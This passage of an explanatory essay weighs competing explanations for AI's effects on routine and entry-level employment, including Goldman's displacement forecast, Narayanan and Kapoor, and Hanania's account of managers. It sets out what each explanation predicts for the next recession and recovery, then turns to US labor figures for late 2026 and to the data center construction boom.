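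On this view, a billing clerk would stop preparing invoices and start checking the ones AI prepares. That protects the clerk's job only if checking takes nearly as much labor as preparing did, or if the company sends out many more invoices. In customer service, the 4.8% fall in employment in a year suggests that the work left for people has not grown enough to replace what AI took over. Employment in most other occupations has changed little, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well.

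In an essay of 9 November 2026, the political writer Richard Hanania listed eight reasons why a middle manager might keep staff whose reports and spreadsheets AI could produce. They include wanting people to boss around, wanting allies in office politics, wanting someone to share the blame when things go wrong, and not wanting to feel like a bad person for cutting jobs. Hanania argues that such motives, and customs that are slow to change, limit how efficient an economy can become.

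He also pointed out that global growth averaged 2.9% a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly less than the 3.2% of the 2010s, so there was no sign of a productivity boom. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Hanania saw hardly any movement in that direction. The prediction's time frame runs to 2030, but unemployment has since fallen.

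The motives Hanania lists are easy to recognize, but listing them doesn't show how many jobs they protect. They also apply more to some jobs than others. A manager may value an assistant's loyalty, but few executives know the names of call center workers, who often work for an outside contractor. This could help explain why customer service has shrunk faster than secretarial work.

The explanations differ more over what will happen in the next recession than over what is happening now. Goldman's economists state their prediction explicitly, while the other three predictions follow from the arguments for the other explanations.

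| Explanation | Routine jobs in the next recession | Routine jobs in the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement is delayed (Goldman) | A steep fall, as firms cut jobs they can already automate | The jobs do not return |
| AI is a normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | An ordinary fall, no worse because of AI | Most return, with more checking and supervising |
| Managers keep unneeded staff (Hanania) | A small fall if customs hold, a steep one if falling profits overrule managers | Managers rehire when they can afford to |
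| Interest rates caused the weak hiring | An ordinary fall | Hiring of young people recovers as rates come down |

If Hanania is right that offices are full of people they don't need, his argument could support Briggs's. A profitable firm can afford a manager who likes having a large team, but a firm that is losing money cannot, so it would lay off the unneeded staff in a bad year. But managers who want large teams should also rehire after a recession, and routine employment did not recover after the last three recessions before the pandemic. This history fits the view that recessions eliminate these jobs permanently better than the view that managers eventually restore them.

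The recovery would be a better test of Briggs's comparison with 2001 and 2008 than the recession. Routine jobs would fall in a downturn under almost any theory, because there is less work in factories and offices. The comparison would hold only if routine jobs stayed down once business returned, while other jobs came back.

### The economy at the end of 2026

The latest figures are mixed but do not amount to a recession. The U.S. economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Brown, 2026). The government also cut its estimate of September's job gains from 60,000 to 3,000. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, the lowest since January 2025.

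Both can happen at once because the labor force is shrinking. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that it shrank by 178,000 people in November and by a million over the past year. With fewer immigrants arriving, the economy needs to create far fewer jobs to keep unemployment low. Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job have one.

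This makes AI's effects harder to see. When workers are scarce, a company that automates its billing may move the clerks to other work instead of dismissing them, and any clerks it dismisses find jobs sooner. It also makes the unemployment rate a weaker warning sign, since people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

Observers widely expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December for the second time since September, because inflation is high and growth has been stronger than forecast. Higher rates could cause the slowdown Briggs has in mind, but Goldman forecasts 2.4% growth and no recession in 2027.

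That forecast is slightly at odds with the October note. The outlook predicts that displacement will increase after 2027 but does not say that a recession will cause it, which suggests that the bank's economists also expect losses simply because more firms will have adopted AI by then. If those losses come during an expansion, they will not follow the pattern of routine jobs that Briggs relied on.

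The data center boom could distort the next comparison with the past. The usual classification counts construction workers as routine, so AI is adding routine jobs on building sites while it may be removing them from offices. Most of the new jobs will end when the buildings are finished. The American Edge Project, an industry-funded advocacy group, expects the boom to create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and 697,000 permanent jobs in operations. If the next recession began with a collapse in data center spending, builders and electricians would lose their jobs, and the steep drop in routine employment would look the same as automation on a chart like Briggs's.
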